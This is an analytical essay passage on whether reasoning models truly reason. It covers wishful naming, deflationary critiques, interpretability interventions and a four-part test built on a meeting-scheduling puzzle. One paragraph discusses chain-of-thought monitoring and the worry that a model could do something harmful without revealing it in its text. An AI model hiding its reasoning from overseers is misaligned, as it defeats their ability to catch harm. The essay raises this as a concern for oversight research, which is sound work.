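McDermott (1976), in *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, complained about programmers who used "wishful mnemonics", naming parts of their programs after the abilities they hoped to produce. In a passage that Quanta Magazine quotes, he says that a researcher who calls the main loop of his program "UNDERSTAND" is begging the question "until proven innocent". The researcher should call it "G0034" instead and see whether he can convince anyone that G0034 implements some part of understanding. *Truly Part of You* quotes a similar test for a program that stores the fact that happiness is a state of mind. If we rename "STATE-OF-MIND" as "G1073", the stored fact looks much less impressive. Ireson-Paine sums up the mistake as naming something after what we would like it to do instead of what it does. Dijkstra (1975) called anthropomorphic terms for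 computing systems "a symptom of professional immaturity".

The complaint applies easily to reasoning models. "The model produced 12,000 thinking tokens" sounds like evidence of thought, but it wouldn't if they were called "G0034 tokens." Kambhampati's group made the same point in a 2026 paper, "Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!"

Names can become harmless, though. Quanta Magazine's writer compares "reasoning" to "horsepower", which nobody takes to mean that an engine contains horses. But "horsepower" no longer misleads anyone because engineers know how an engine works and can measure its horsepower. "Reasoning model" is harmless only as long as readers take it to mean a model trained to write text before it answers.

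Dismissive names need the same scrutiny. Hussain, Mata and Wulff, in *A rebuttal of two common deflationary stances against LLM cognition*, criticise people who call models "just" next-token predictors without specifying which ability is missing. Cappelen and Dever point out that a hundred-dollar bill is dyed linen and cotton but still worth a hundred dollars. They also note that "recall", the word they use to explain Kambhampati's theory of approximate retrieval, itself names something minds do. If we renamed approximate retrieval "G1073", the new name would explain nothing until somebody specified what G1073 can't do.

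McDermott's test is also useful for interpretability research. The Dallas experiment passes it. If we call the Texas features "group 1" and the California features "group 2", replacing group 1 with group 2 still changes the answer from "Austin" to "Sacramento". A supposed reasoning feature that responds to "Let's break down" loses most of its appeal if we call it by a number instead of "reasoning feature".

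### Is ordinary observation enough?

Cappelen and Dever would keep the question. They think the answer is yes, and that we can see this without looking inside the model. They start from simple observations, such as ChatGPT understanding and answering a question about the capital of France. Then they add what answering questions normally involves. Anything that reliably answers questions on a topic knows about it, and anything that knows things has beliefs. Answering is an action, actions involve intentions, and intentions involve goals. Anything that can choose actions to suit its goals and answers to suit the questions can reason.

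They treat these links as evidence, not as definitions, so Blockhead isn't a counterexample. If we see Jones standing over a corpse and holding a knife, the mere possibility that he is innocent doesn't make us less confident that he committed the murder.

They answer doubts about the starting point by arguing that people are extremely good at telling things with minds from things without, with a success rate they would put well above 99%. We hardly ever think a refrigerator has a mind, and even ELIZA, a simple early chatbot, fooled people only briefly.

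But people built up that record by judging other people, animals and household objects, so it is weak evidence of how well they judge a system trained on trillions of words that people wrote. Such a system could show the usual signs of thought for some reason other than thinking. Cappelen and Dever discuss a version of this worry in a footnote, and answer that our judgements don't seem to depend on what sort of body a thing has, since we readily ascribe thoughts to fictional creatures quite unlike us. With chatbots, however, the sign we go by is fluent language, and those fictional creatures usually have that too.

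The link from answers to reasoning is weaker still. In one of Cappelen and Dever's examples, four runners finish a race, exactly two of them tie, and Claude correctly says that 36 outcomes are possible. There are 6 ways to choose the pair that ties and 6 ways to order the pair and the other two runners. Cappelen and Dever think we should assume by default that Claude reasoned its way to this answer, though they accept that one can also memorise an answer. We can ignore that possibility for a person who has never seen the problem, but not for a model trained on much of the internet, so we should at least change the problem. With five runners, the answer is 10 × 24 = 240.

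They also argue that finding a procedure inside a model is neither sufficient nor necessary for reasoning. It isn't sufficient, they say, because researchers supply the labels. If the image that most activates a neuron looks like a dog's snout to us, something other than that resemblance must make the neuron represent snouts for the model. This is a good objection to labels based only on the strongest activations, as BERT's neuron 221 showed. It is weaker against experiments in which researchers change an activation and correctly predict the new answer.

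Cappelen and Dever use an example from grammar to show that someone can follow rules without using them to produce each sentence. They imagine a speaker who has the rules of syntax in her brain but consults them only occasionally, to correct the quick heuristics that produce her sentences. They would say that she follows the rules, even if the corrections came from a linguist or from the habits of her community. A scan of her brain while she spoke would reveal only the heuristics. Similarly, a model might follow modus ponens even if nobody can find that step inside it.

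On this view, a model might count as following a rule because its training rewarded answers that fit the rule, even if it learned only a set of shortcuts. That may be a reasonable use of the word "follow", but it doesn't help us predict what the model will do in a case that training never covered, where the rule and the shortcuts can give different answers. We need the controlled tests and interventions that Millière and Buckner recommend to find that out.

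### What depends on the answer

Bubeck prefers to discuss what models can do because OpenAI is trying to build something that speeds up scientific research. When discussing disc puzzles, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) similarly cares only whether models are useful once we understand their limitations. Marcus replied that he can still criticise claims that human-level AI is imminent, even though models are useful.

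Mitchell wants the right answer for the right reason, but she doesn't insist on this in every case. She told Quanta Magazine that AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures, relies on statistical associations that nobody understands but that seem to work. Tal Linzen, a researcher at New York University and Google, wants a system that applies an algorithm reliably, whether or not we call that reasoning.

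These positions conflict mainly over answers that nobody can check in time, like the medical diagnosis discussed earlier. If a model has diagnosed 990 of 1,000 patients correctly, we know roughly what to expect for similar patients, but not for one with an unusual combination of illnesses.

How a model works also affects how it fails. Suppose it gets 10% of its answers wrong. If it follows a sound procedure but makes random errors, we can run it three times and take the majority answer. Two or more of the three runs will be wrong only about 2.8% of the time. If it instead uses a shortcut that fails on a tenth of the cases, all three runs are likely to give the same wrong answer, so the error rate stays at about 10%. The agreement between runs also makes those wrong answers look more trustworthy.

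The word "reasoning" is less useful to people who supervise models by reading their chains of thought. Neel Nanda, who worked out how a network adds on a circle, told Robert Wiblin in an interview that this kind of monitoring is "so convenient, yet it is also very fragile". Whether a model reasons well or only retrieves familiar steps, its text may or may not include what led it to its answer. A supervisor needs to know whether the model could do something harmful without revealing it in the text. OpenAI's search for necessary reasoning hidden in unrelated text addresses that directly, without requiring a definition of reasoning.

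### Four questions about a scheduling puzzle

*Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) recommends replacing "does it have a mind?" with questions about which tasks a model can reliably perform and what kind of agency people are attributing to it. We can divide "can it reason?" in a similar way.

Suppose four people want the same meeting room. Ann asks for 9 to 10, Ben for 9:30 to 11:30, Cara for 10 to 11 and Dev for 11 to 1. How many can use it? A model writes a few lines and correctly answers three: Ann, Cara and Dev. One sound procedure is to accept the meeting that finishes first, discard any that overlap with it, and repeat. But a model that always accepted the shortest remaining meeting would have chosen the same three people.

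| Question | Test |
|---|---|
| Does the method work for other puzzles of this kind? | Change the times, the story and the number of meetings |
| Do the written steps affect the answer? | Alter a step and let the model continue |
| What procedure does the model use internally? | Swap activations between two versions of the puzzle |
| How often is it right? | Mark a large random sample of new puzzles |

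To test generality, we can give the model times for which the shortcut fails. If Ann wants 9 to 11, Ben 10:30 to 11:30 and Cara 11 to 1, the sound procedure fits in Ann and Cara. The shortcut picks Ben because his meeting is the shortest, which rules out the other two. We should also replace the meetings with trains that need the same platform, and try forty trains as well as three. A model that fails only with forty may have lost track somewhere, but one that can't schedule three probably has a method tied to meetings.

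To test whether the model relies on its written steps, we go back to the first puzzle. Suppose the model has written "Ann finishes at 10". We change this to "Ann finishes at 10:30" and let it continue. If it relies on what is written, it should now reject Cara and answer two, Ann and Dev. If it still answers three, it may have found the answer before writing anything, or it may have reread the question and corrected the mistake, in which case the correction will often be visible in the text. We can also repeat the test with forty meetings, which are much harder to schedule without written steps.

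The third test requires access to the model's weights. The sound procedure must track when the last accepted meeting ends. Researchers could look for activations that encode this time, copy them from a run in which Ann finishes at 10:30 into one in which she finishes at 10, and see whether the model turns Cara away. If the same swap works for trains, the procedure doesn't depend on the story. If the swap does nothing, the model may store the time somewhere else or use another sound method, so a failure is weaker evidence than a success.

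We can estimate how reliable a model is by counting its mistakes on a sample of puzzles. A model with an error rate of 1% would solve 300 puzzles without a mistake only about 5% of the time, because 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 0.05. If a model gets all 300 right, we can therefore be fairly confident that its error rate is below 1%. This applies only to puzzles from the same source, so testing the model on hospital rotas with forty nurses and a dozen special rules would require a separate sample of such rotas.

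The four answers needn't agree. One model could get all 300 puzzles right with the shortcut if awkward overlaps were rare in the sample, while another used the sound procedure but lost track in one puzzle out of ten. An office that handles similar requests every day would do better with the first model, but someone with one very unusual timetable should run the second several times instead.
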